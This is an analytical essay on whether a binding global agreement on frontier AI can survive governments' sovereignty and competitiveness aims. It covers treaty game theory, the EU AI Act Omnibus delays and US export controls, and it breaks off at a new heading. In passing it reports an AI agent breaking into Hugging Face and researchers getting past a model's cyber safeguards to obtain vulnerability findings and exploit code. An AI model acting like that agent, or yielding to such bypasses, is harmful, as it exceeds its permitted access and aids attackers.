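# Can a binding global agreement on frontier AI hold when major powers treat AI as economic sovereignty?

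## What it takes for a binding agreement to hold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes energy, data, skilled people, capital and a lot of compute (the computing power used to train or run AI, often counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have all of these. Governments want the economic strength and independence these models bring. Many also want common rules against the worst harms, such as help with biological or cyber attacks or a loss of human control over the most advanced systems. These goals can conflict, because a rule that binds everyone slows both the leaders and those trying to catch up.

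Lawmakers often identify frontier models by a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 United States executive order, rescinded in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute.

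A binding agreement, unlike a declaration or a voluntary pledge, creates obligations under international law, but it has limited power to hold states to them. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), describes joining a treaty as voluntary in two senses. Nobody can oblige a state to negotiate, sign or ratify, and the means of forcing a state to comply once it has ratified are often ineffective. A party can also withdraw, which ends its obligations after due notice.

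An agreement holds if its main parties stay in, mostly comply, and keep it in force when complying requires them to give something up. The last condition matters because parties can comply with an agreement that changes nothing. Barrett calls the record of treaty compliance exemplary, but he suggests that governments may sign only what they would have done alone. *Prisoners to me, me, me* (Times Higher Education, 2003), a review of his book *Environment and Statecraft*, reports that he considers an agreement a failure if it achieves little more than what would have happened anyway. By that test, a ban on models that nobody plans to train would fail even if every party complied.

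### Three kinds of AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a state's or bloc's aim to control the AI infrastructure, models or rules it depends on. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, examines the layers of AI production from minerals and energy to chips, models and governance. It rates China a leader in every layer, the United States in every layer except physical inputs, and the EU's member states in every layer except computing hardware. It concludes that full self-sufficiency is infeasible for almost any country. Governments pursue partial sovereignty for security, economic value, a fit with local language and law, and a stronger position when states write international rules.

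A different division is more useful for safety rules. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published in July by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, separates three claims that governments tend to bundle.

Infrastructure sovereignty is national or regional control over compute, data centres and cloud services. Stauffacher regards it as mainly a matter of resilience and largely compatible with international coordination. He points to June 2026, when attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf because the computing there supported one side's military operations. The outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting. A government can respond by building its own cloud without rejecting any safety rule.

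Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train frontier-class models at home. It conflicts directly with a limit on large training runs or a duty to test models before release, because both would restrict the work the government wants to speed up. The closer a rival is in capability, the more a country loses by accepting such rules. Stauffacher argues that this kind of competition can erode a country's incentive to accept outside safety constraints.

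Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content. The resulting patchwork of laws is a nuisance for companies, but regulatory sovereignty conflicts with a safety agreement only to the extent that the agreement limits domestic choices. A treaty confined to a few extreme risks, the kind Stauffacher proposes, would leave most of these choices to national governments.

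Stauffacher argues for these categories but does not test them. The line between infrastructure and capability is less clear than he suggests, because a data centre bought for resilience can often train models too. A government could also cite its right to regulate when it really wants to keep foreign inspectors out of its laboratories. Still, the categories help an observer judge whether sovereignty is defeating safety. A new national cloud is weak evidence of this, much weaker than a government dropping a testing duty to help its leading model developer.

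### The crowding-out claim and its rival

Crowding out is the weakening, delay or refusal of safety cooperation because of sovereignty or competitiveness aims. Everything hangs on "because", so the claim needs a form in which it could turn out false. It predicts three kinds of conduct:

- A government postpones or thins out safety duties that it has already adopted, and gives competitiveness as the reason.
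- A government makes talks on AI safety depend on a trade concession, such as looser export controls (limits on selling or transferring goods, software or services to foreigners).
- A government withholds its signature from a common text in order to protect its own lead or its freedom to build.

None of these is proof on its own. Safety duties can be delayed because the technical standards are not ready, and a government can refuse a text because it is bad. The reasons officials gave at the time therefore matter, as does whether the same government accepted similar duties where no rival stood to gain. Competitiveness framing, which presents a policy mainly as a way to gain or keep economic advantage over rivals, is a warning sign, though politicians also use it to justify decisions they made for other reasons. If the governments that push hardest for their own frontier models still take on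 burdensome safety duties on time, the claim is wrong.

The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect any deal to be unenforceable. They will instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. An absence of treaty talks on frontier AI might therefore reflect poor verification (the inspections, declarations and monitoring that parties use to check on each other) more than any wish for sovereignty. By the same reasoning, a signed declaration is weak evidence that cooperation is healthy.

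The rival claim is that dependence makes states want common rules more. A country that cannot build frontier models has little influence over how others build them, and its laws apply to a model only when someone offers it there. An international rule is its best chance of having a say. Tanner and colleagues found that for the United States, China and the EU, sovereignty is about expanding markets and covering weak points such as semiconductors, while for other countries it is about coping with the dominance of the largest powers. If the rival claim is right, the states most worried about dependence should sign early and push for stronger texts than the leading states offer.

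Stauffacher expects most countries to reject any binding regime that looks like an attempt by the technology's owners to stop others from catching up, so he wants the agreement to include commitments on access to AI. He also cites a 2024 United Nations count in which 118 countries were party to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. The count does not show whether those countries lacked interest or were not invited.

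The two claims concern different states, so both may be true. If they are, a hundred dependent states could give a treaty legitimacy and money, but they have no frontier models to restrain, and whether the agreement held would still depend on the few states that do.

### Why treaties must enforce themselves

A court can enforce a contract within a country, but no institution can compel a state to honour a treaty, though the International Court of Justice can put pressure on it. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* therefore assumes that a treaty has to be self-enforcing. This means that no party does better by leaving or cheating after accounting for the others' response (individually rational), the parties together do not do better by abandoning the deal (collectively rational), and they can accept its terms as just (fair).

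The difficulty is structured like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both complied than if both cheated. Cooperation can last if the game is repeated, because a player that cheats in one round can expect the other to retaliate in the next.

Barrett distinguishes between deterring members from cheating and deterring countries from staying out. The largest violation worth worrying about is a member behaving exactly as it would outside the treaty. If the other parties can credibly threaten enough to stop that, smaller threats will stop smaller violations. Deterring non-participation therefore deters cheating too, so treaty designers should work out how to deter members from leaving before they focus on tracking every violation.

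Threats of punishment are hard to make credible because punishment usually hurts the states that carry it out. Bigger violations call for harsher punishments, which hurt the punishers more, and at some point nobody believes the threat. Barrett therefore concludes that cooperation is often hardest where the gains from it are largest. Penalties can still work. The parties to the ozone treaty credibly threatened trade restrictions against states that stayed out. Barrett advises negotiators to work out what kind of agreement they could enforce before they argue about targets.

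The number of parties also matters. Two parties who are patient enough can sustain full cooperation if they interact repeatedly. Barrett finds that with three or more parties who are free to renegotiate, there may be no self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation, and governments have to settle for something weaker. He was writing about environmental problems that involve up to 190 countries. Frontier AI has far fewer builders, which ought to help, but the debate over relative gains gives a reason to doubt that it does.

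### Relative gains

Realists in international relations theory say that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, so a state may turn down a deal that makes it richer if its rival would gain more. Grieco (1988) made this case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* against the liberal institutionalists, who held that international institutions can help self-interested states cooperate. He argued that they had misunderstood how the lack of a world government affects states' willingness to cooperate.

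Two replies followed. Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that the effect fades as the number of competitors grows. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), tied states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, where others had assumed that states either care about relative gains or do not. Grieco, Powell and Snidal then debated the issue in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of competitors does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

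Snidal's result is unfavorable to an agreement on frontier AI, because a contest with two leading states is the case in which he agrees with the realists. Having few players makes a treaty easier to enforce, but it also makes each player watch the others more closely.

Powell's work suggests that a state has reason to worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could later use it for coercion. Fearon counts something as a relative-gains problem only if, however the parties divide the benefits, at least one of them refuses because it fears the other will use its new strength against it. The problem is then one of commitment, since the stronger party cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength. A government that worries only about the long-run welfare of its high-technology firms is bargaining for better terms. Fearon found little evidence that states feared such exploitation in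 the trade disputes realists had cited, including Grieco's own case of American and European talks on non-tariff barriers.

This distinction matters when officials object to a safety rule on grounds of competitiveness. A better division of costs might answer the objection if they worry about lost sales, but not if they fear the other side would gain a military lead. Officials often raise both concerns about frontier AI in the same speech, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one drives the decision.

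### A repeated game with late detection

A small model shows how these forces combine. Two states have agreed to limit some activity, say the training of models above a certain size. In each round each state complies or cheats, and the payoffs are these, with the row state's payoff first:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

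Each state values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient states. Both states comply until one of them discovers cheating, and after that both cheat for good. The other state discovers a violation L rounds after it starts, a delay called the detection lag.

A state that always complies collects 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1−δ) in all. A state that starts cheating collects 5 for L rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth [5(1−δ^L) + δ^L]/(1−δ). Compliance pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ) leaves 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, or

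δ^L ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.50.

The fraction divides the extra gain from cheating undetected by what a cheater loses on discovery, measured from the same payoff of 5. The discount factor must be at least 0.50 if discovery takes one round, 0.71 if it takes two, and 0.84 if it takes four. Fearon's continuous-time model yields the same condition in different notation.

His model also shows why lopsided deals are fragile. If the parties still share 6 from mutual compliance but split it 4 and 2, the ratio for the state with 2 rises from 0.50 under the equal split to (5−2)/(5−1) = 0.75. The worse-off party is the one that breaks the agreement, so whether the agreement holds depends on that party's share.

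Relative gains enter by subtracting from each state's payoff w times what its rival gets. With w = 0 a state cares only about itself, and with w = 1 it cares only about the difference. Cheating alone is still worth 5, because the rival gets nothing. Mutual compliance falls to 3−3w and mutual cheating to 1−w. The ratio becomes

(2+3w)/(4+w),

which is 0.78 at w = 0.5. At w = 1 it reaches 1, and cooperation fails for any state that discounts the future at all. The reason is simple: when only the difference counts, mutual compliance and mutual cheating are both worth zero, so discovery costs a cheater nothing.

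A penalty has the opposite effect. If w = 0 and the other party responds to cheating with a further sanction that cuts the cheater's payoff after detection from 1 to 0, the ratio drops to (5−3)/(5−0) = 0.40.

| Lowest discount factor at which compliance pays | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state counts only its own payoff (w = 0) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Same, with a penalty after detection | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
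| Each state subtracts half its rival's payoff (w = 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff (w = 1) | none | none | none |

With these numbers, one extra round of delay in detection weakens the agreement more than the penalty strengthens it. Moderate concern about the rival weakens it more than the delay does.

Penalties can help even between pure rivals if they hurt the cheater more than the punisher. At w = 1, if the sanction reduces the cheater's payoff to 0 while the punisher keeps its 1, the ratio falls from 1 to 5/6, or 0.83, and a patient state will comply. If the sanction also reduces the punisher's payoff to 0, the ratio returns to 1. A trade ban that costs both economies equally would therefore not restrain two governments that care only about who is ahead.

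### What the game leaves out

The model's most serious omission is the possibility that the game ends. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on a political scientist's website, notes that the model stops applying once either player can destroy its opponent, because there is then no next round in which to retaliate. Some people expect frontier AI to give its leader a decisive and lasting advantage, and a government that believes this will give almost no weight to the threat of later punishment. A government with a milder version of this belief might value next year at 95 percent of this year but think there is a one-in-four chance each year that the contest will end, with nothing left to gain or lose. Its effective discount factor would be 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71. That is just enough to sustain compliance if violations are discovered within two years,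 but too low if discovery takes three.

The game also starts after the bargaining is over, with one agreement already chosen. Fearon added the bargaining stage and found that patience has two opposing effects. States that care about the future are easier to hold to a deal, but they also have more reason to hold out for a better one, because they will live with its terms for longer. In his worked example, with payoffs discounted at 10 percent a year, the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time in the slowest equilibrium, and the average wait is one year. At 5 percent, his formula gives an average wait of two years. A long delay in reaching a treaty on frontier AI could therefore be a sign that governments expect it to last.

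The game also doesn't let states build up strength as they play. In Fearon's later model, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states arm to deter each other, arming makes the status quo worth less to them, and the two effects reinforce each other. The payoffs in the table above stay fixed, but in a technology race the gain from cheating may grow from one round to the next.

Detection in the game is slow but perfect. Real monitors miss violations and raise false alarms, and under a rule of permanent retaliation a single false alarm would destroy the agreement. Real parties would investigate, argue and probably forgive, which protects agreements from accidents but also makes cheating less risky. The game's penalty is also automatic, which ignores Barrett's point that punishing others also hurts the punisher. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of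 Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite studies of individual contracting in which coercive sanctions may have weakened the parties' own willingness to keep their word, and they suspect that too much outside enforcement could do the same to states. That concern applies more to an outside enforcer than to parties that retaliate for themselves.

Finally, each state in the game is a single player that decides whether to comply. But companies train most frontier models, so a government may break an agreement unintentionally because it did not know what a laboratory on its territory was doing. Its rivals would then have to decide whether to believe that it did not know.

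## The European Union: technological sovereignty and the delay of the AI Act

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, the EU's executive. The EU has since drawn two policies from it. One lightens the rules on business, including parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The other aims to give Europe more computing capacity and cloud services of its own. Officials defend both on grounds of competitiveness, but only the first postponed safety duties the EU had already adopted.

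EU leaders asked for action on Draghi's findings in October 2024, and in November their Budapest declaration called for a "simplification revolution" in EU law. Since February 2025 the Commission has responded with ten omnibus packages, which amend laws in bulk. The seventh, of 19 November 2025, contained the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### What the Omnibus delayed

The AI Act regulates AI applications separately from the models they run on. An application, which the Act calls an "AI system", counts as high-risk if it serves sensitive purposes such as hiring, education or policing, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep technical documentation and, before selling a system, show that it meets the Act's requirements.

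The Commission first proposed to delay these duties for up to 16 months, until it could confirm that the necessary technical standards were available. In March 2026 the Council, where the member states' governments meet, replaced this with fixed dates, which the European Parliament accepted in May. The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

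| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
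| Commission enforcement of those model duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

The delay will have effects after 2028, because a later start leaves more products outside the rules. If a provider sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, that type of system stays exempt until the provider significantly changes its design.

Some duties also became lighter, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies must now support AI literacy among their staff rather than ensure it. Machinery leaves the full high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law. On other points, lawmakers were stricter than the Commission. They restored a duty to register systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk category, and banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images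 of real people without their consent.

### The duties on frontier models

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Omnibus did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks these providers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks and loss of control. An international agreement on frontier AI would cover much the same risks.

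Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), public talk of a recall in connection with actual incidents was new.

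The Omnibus changed little here, and mostly added supervision. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. For these applications, its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. But the premises must be in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work elsewhere. Only an agreement with the United States could allow European inspectors to enter a laboratory in California.

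The Omnibus did weaken the rules for AI models slightly in one respect. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, but the Commission can no longer approve such a code and give it general validity across the EU. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

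The first real case came in July 2026, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

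The Commission was still collecting information at that point. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, urged it to follow up with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. The signatories also objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results. Staffing is a constraint. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, 38 of them on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. The frontier duties are in force on schedule, but it is not yet clear how strictly the Commission will enforce them against a company that resists.

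### The Technological Sovereignty Package

On 3 June 2026, two weeks before Parliament's final vote on the Omnibus, the Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) lists the contents: a second Chips Act, an open-source strategy, a roadmap for digital technology and AI in energy, and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Draghi had recommended a Cloud and AI Development Act.

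The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) addresses the EU's shortage of data centres, which forces companies to send critical work to foreign infrastructure, and its dependence on foreign suppliers. Three non-EU companies control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market, while the share held by EU providers fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. The Commission fears that foreign law could force these suppliers to hand over European data, or that a decision made abroad could interrupt their service. The cut-off of American models that same month was an example of such an interruption.

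The proposal aims to triple EU capacity within five to seven years by simplifying the rules for building data centres and supporting selected strategic projects. A joint research initiative would also develop European technology, including frontier AI.

The proposal uses public purchasing to reduce dependence. It defines four levels of sovereignty for cloud services, and a provider can have its service assessed and formally recognised at one of them. Level 1 requires the provider to process and store data on infrastructure in the EU. Level 2 also requires the provider to demonstrate its independence. Member states would assess risks to decide which level each public service needs, and public buyers would choose suppliers accordingly. A foreign company could still sell to private customers, but it could lose public contracts that require a level it cannot reach.

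Foreign suppliers object to the criteria in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, set out its objection in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). The Commission answers that the criteria are transparent and non-discriminatory, and that companies from partner countries will have access to the market if they meet the required level.

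Other critics consider the proposal too weak. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the research group Open Future, that the proposal will probably preserve the status quo. It treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem and reserves stricter treatment for activities that help preserve public order, a threshold that many public services would not meet. If the critics are right, foreign suppliers have less to fear than they claim.

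The proposal cannot become law until Parliament and the Council both approve it, and members of Parliament were still working on it in November 2026. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reports that several members argued it should give Europe more control over essential technology and help European industry grow.

In Stauffacher's terms, the proposal is mostly about infrastructure sovereignty, which need not conflict with safety rules. Its frontier AI research is aimed at capability, but that is a small part of the proposal so far. The Commission says the proposal reinforces the aims of the AI Act, and that the Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

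### Why the high-risk duties gave way

Officials justified the Omnibus by citing competitiveness and, at least once, sovereignty. On 13 March 2026 Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council presidency, said that streamlining the AI rules "is essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty". She also promised "a more competitive Europe" in the same Council release, which EACCNY reproduced in *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. In May the European Commission presented the deal as part of its agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness" (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). When the Council adopted the law in June, Raouna again spoke of competitiveness but did not mention sovereignty.

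Raouna's sovereignty argument is difficult to follow. The delay applies equally to American and European sellers of high-risk systems, so it does not directly reduce dependence on foreign technology. It could help if European firms gained more from the extra time than their rivals did, but she did not make that case. The decision seems to have been about costs, with "sovereignty" used as a fashionable label.

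The law's preamble gives a different reason for the delay. In it, lawmakers blame late standards, guidance and national authorities, and conclude that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The preamble mentions competitiveness in a passage about developing further standards, but not in the one that moves the dates. Most member states were indeed late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point for supervision, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

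Still, the missing standards did not make a delay inevitable. General-purpose models have no technical standards either. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission put off work on them to try out the code of practice first. The model duties went ahead anyway because companies had the code to follow. High-risk systems had no finished substitute for standards, although the Commission can write common specifications and guidance itself. The final text also loosened the link between the delay and the missing standards. Under the original proposal, the duties could have started as soon as the standards were ready, but the fixed dates hold them until December 2027 even if the standards arrive early, which suits companies that want certainty.

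A third explanation is pressure from the United States. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, attributes the EU's move from safety towards competitiveness to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. American hostility to EU digital rules is real. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in 2026 under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

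Pressure from European business and the lack of preparation explain the Omnibus better than American pressure does. If American pressure had shaped it, the duties on frontier models should have been weakened first, since they fall mainly on American companies. Mistral is the only European company among the six signatories Soares names. Those duties survived almost intact, and the AI Office gained powers over the same companies' applications. The postponed duties apply to anyone who sells hiring software, medical devices or lifts, and many of those sellers are European. The special treatment for machinery, a strong European industry, is also consistent with pressure from European business. American pressure could still matter when the Commission has to decide whether to fine a frontier developer.

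The case therefore supports part of the crowding-out claim. The EU postponed safety duties it had already adopted, and its officials gave competitiveness as a reason, though unready standards and authorities caused much of the delay. Sovereignty in the strict sense played very little part. The duties on frontier AI took effect on time, and the Commission signed an international call for AI oversight in September 2026, which suggests it has not given up on common rules.

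However, the EU had little to lose by keeping the frontier duties, because it has few frontier developers to protect and the costs fall mostly on foreign companies. Its record is less reassuring where a domestic developer might lose. Chatham House notes that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for frontier models during the original negotiations. If the new research money produces European frontier models, the next revision of the AI Act will test the EU's commitment to these duties more than the Omnibus did.

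## United States export controls on chips and models

Most frontier AI developers are in the United States, but the federal government relies on voluntary testing, while the EU imposes legal obligations. To restrict advanced AI by law, the US government uses export controls, which it has applied to AI chips since 2022. In June 2026 it applied them to two AI models, and their developer shut both off worldwide.

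### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. A company may need a licence to export a listed item, depending on its destination, user and purpose. The controls still apply after the first sale, so a distributor who resells a chip across another border may also need a licence. They also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Taiwan makes most advanced chips.

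BIS grades chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800.

### What each step meant for Chinese developers

The October 2022 rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best data-centre chips to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower links to other chips kept it outside the rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the test to focus on processing performance, which brought the H800 under the rules too. Chinese developers still had weaker Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, smuggled chips, and American chips they could rent in data centres abroad.

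In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control chips in those other countries through its AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. The rule also controlled some model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so renting chips abroad remained possible. That December it loosened controls on sales to China itself, opening the way for Nvidia's H200 chip. According to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026), the reason was that restricting sales to China would only hand the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

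The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers compute provided to companies from Macau and other places under an American arms embargo, and to subsidiaries of any of these companies, wherever they are. Significant means more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), counted across all data centres that work together as one. A data centre that already serves such customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

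Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s. Running continuously at 40 percent of peak speed, they would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the point at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 12 million TPP threshold therefore lets Chinese companies run models abroad and train small ones, but not train at the frontier on rented American chips. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

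Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. BIS unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests that the White House sees it as economic policy as well as security policy. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, and mentions national security but not the safety of the models trained.

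### The June 2026 cut-off

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test frontier models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order did not create a licensing system. A week later the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers find them.

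Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an administration official said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

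On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring a licence before anyone outside the United States, or any foreigner inside it, could use either model. The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The company called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to all developers would halt every new release.

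Within a week more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still available only to American organisations while Anthropic negotiated over access for its foreign partners.

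The government did not publish its order, so the terms of the settlement are known mostly from Anthropic. The company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to report serious bypasses of its safeguards quickly, and to devote staff and compute to joint research. It is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of such bypasses, which would measure how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The arrangement rests on promises, and neither side has published a standard for when the government would step in again.

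It is doubtful that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerability that Amazon's researchers had exploited, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result. But the order was also badly designed for the danger the government described, because the letter restricted only foreigners and a bypass works just as well for American criminals. Reiners thinks officials panicked and used the only legal tool they had, which is plausible and would explain the poor fit.

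The episode still counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out claim. The government had made American dominance in AI a central aim, but it took a leading American developer's newest models off the market for 18 days over a safety concern.

### Europe's answer

European officials called for both independence and cooperation. On 14 June Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the problem a "shared challenge", according to The Decoder. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and urged swift adoption of measures to reduce dependence, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S.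 AI access cut* (2026). In the same remarks she called for cooperation on powerful AI models, so for her at least, dependence was a reason to want common rules as well as European technology.

AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from political rivals including Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of President Macron's party, and Jordan Bardella of the French far right. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who once worked for Meta, wanted Europe to reserve its data and market first for European technology and build its own frontier AI.

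On 28 June, Austria's government released a letter in which Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, proposed that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, market access and capital, but Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) notes that he did not explain how the plan could be carried out. The move would not have avoided US export controls, because transferring a controlled model from California to Vienna is itself an export and would have required a licence from the department that had just cut off Anthropic's foreign users.

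The reaction was strong, but the European Commission had published its sovereignty package nine days before Lutnick's letter. The cut-off gave the package a vivid example and new supporters.

### Promoting American AI abroad

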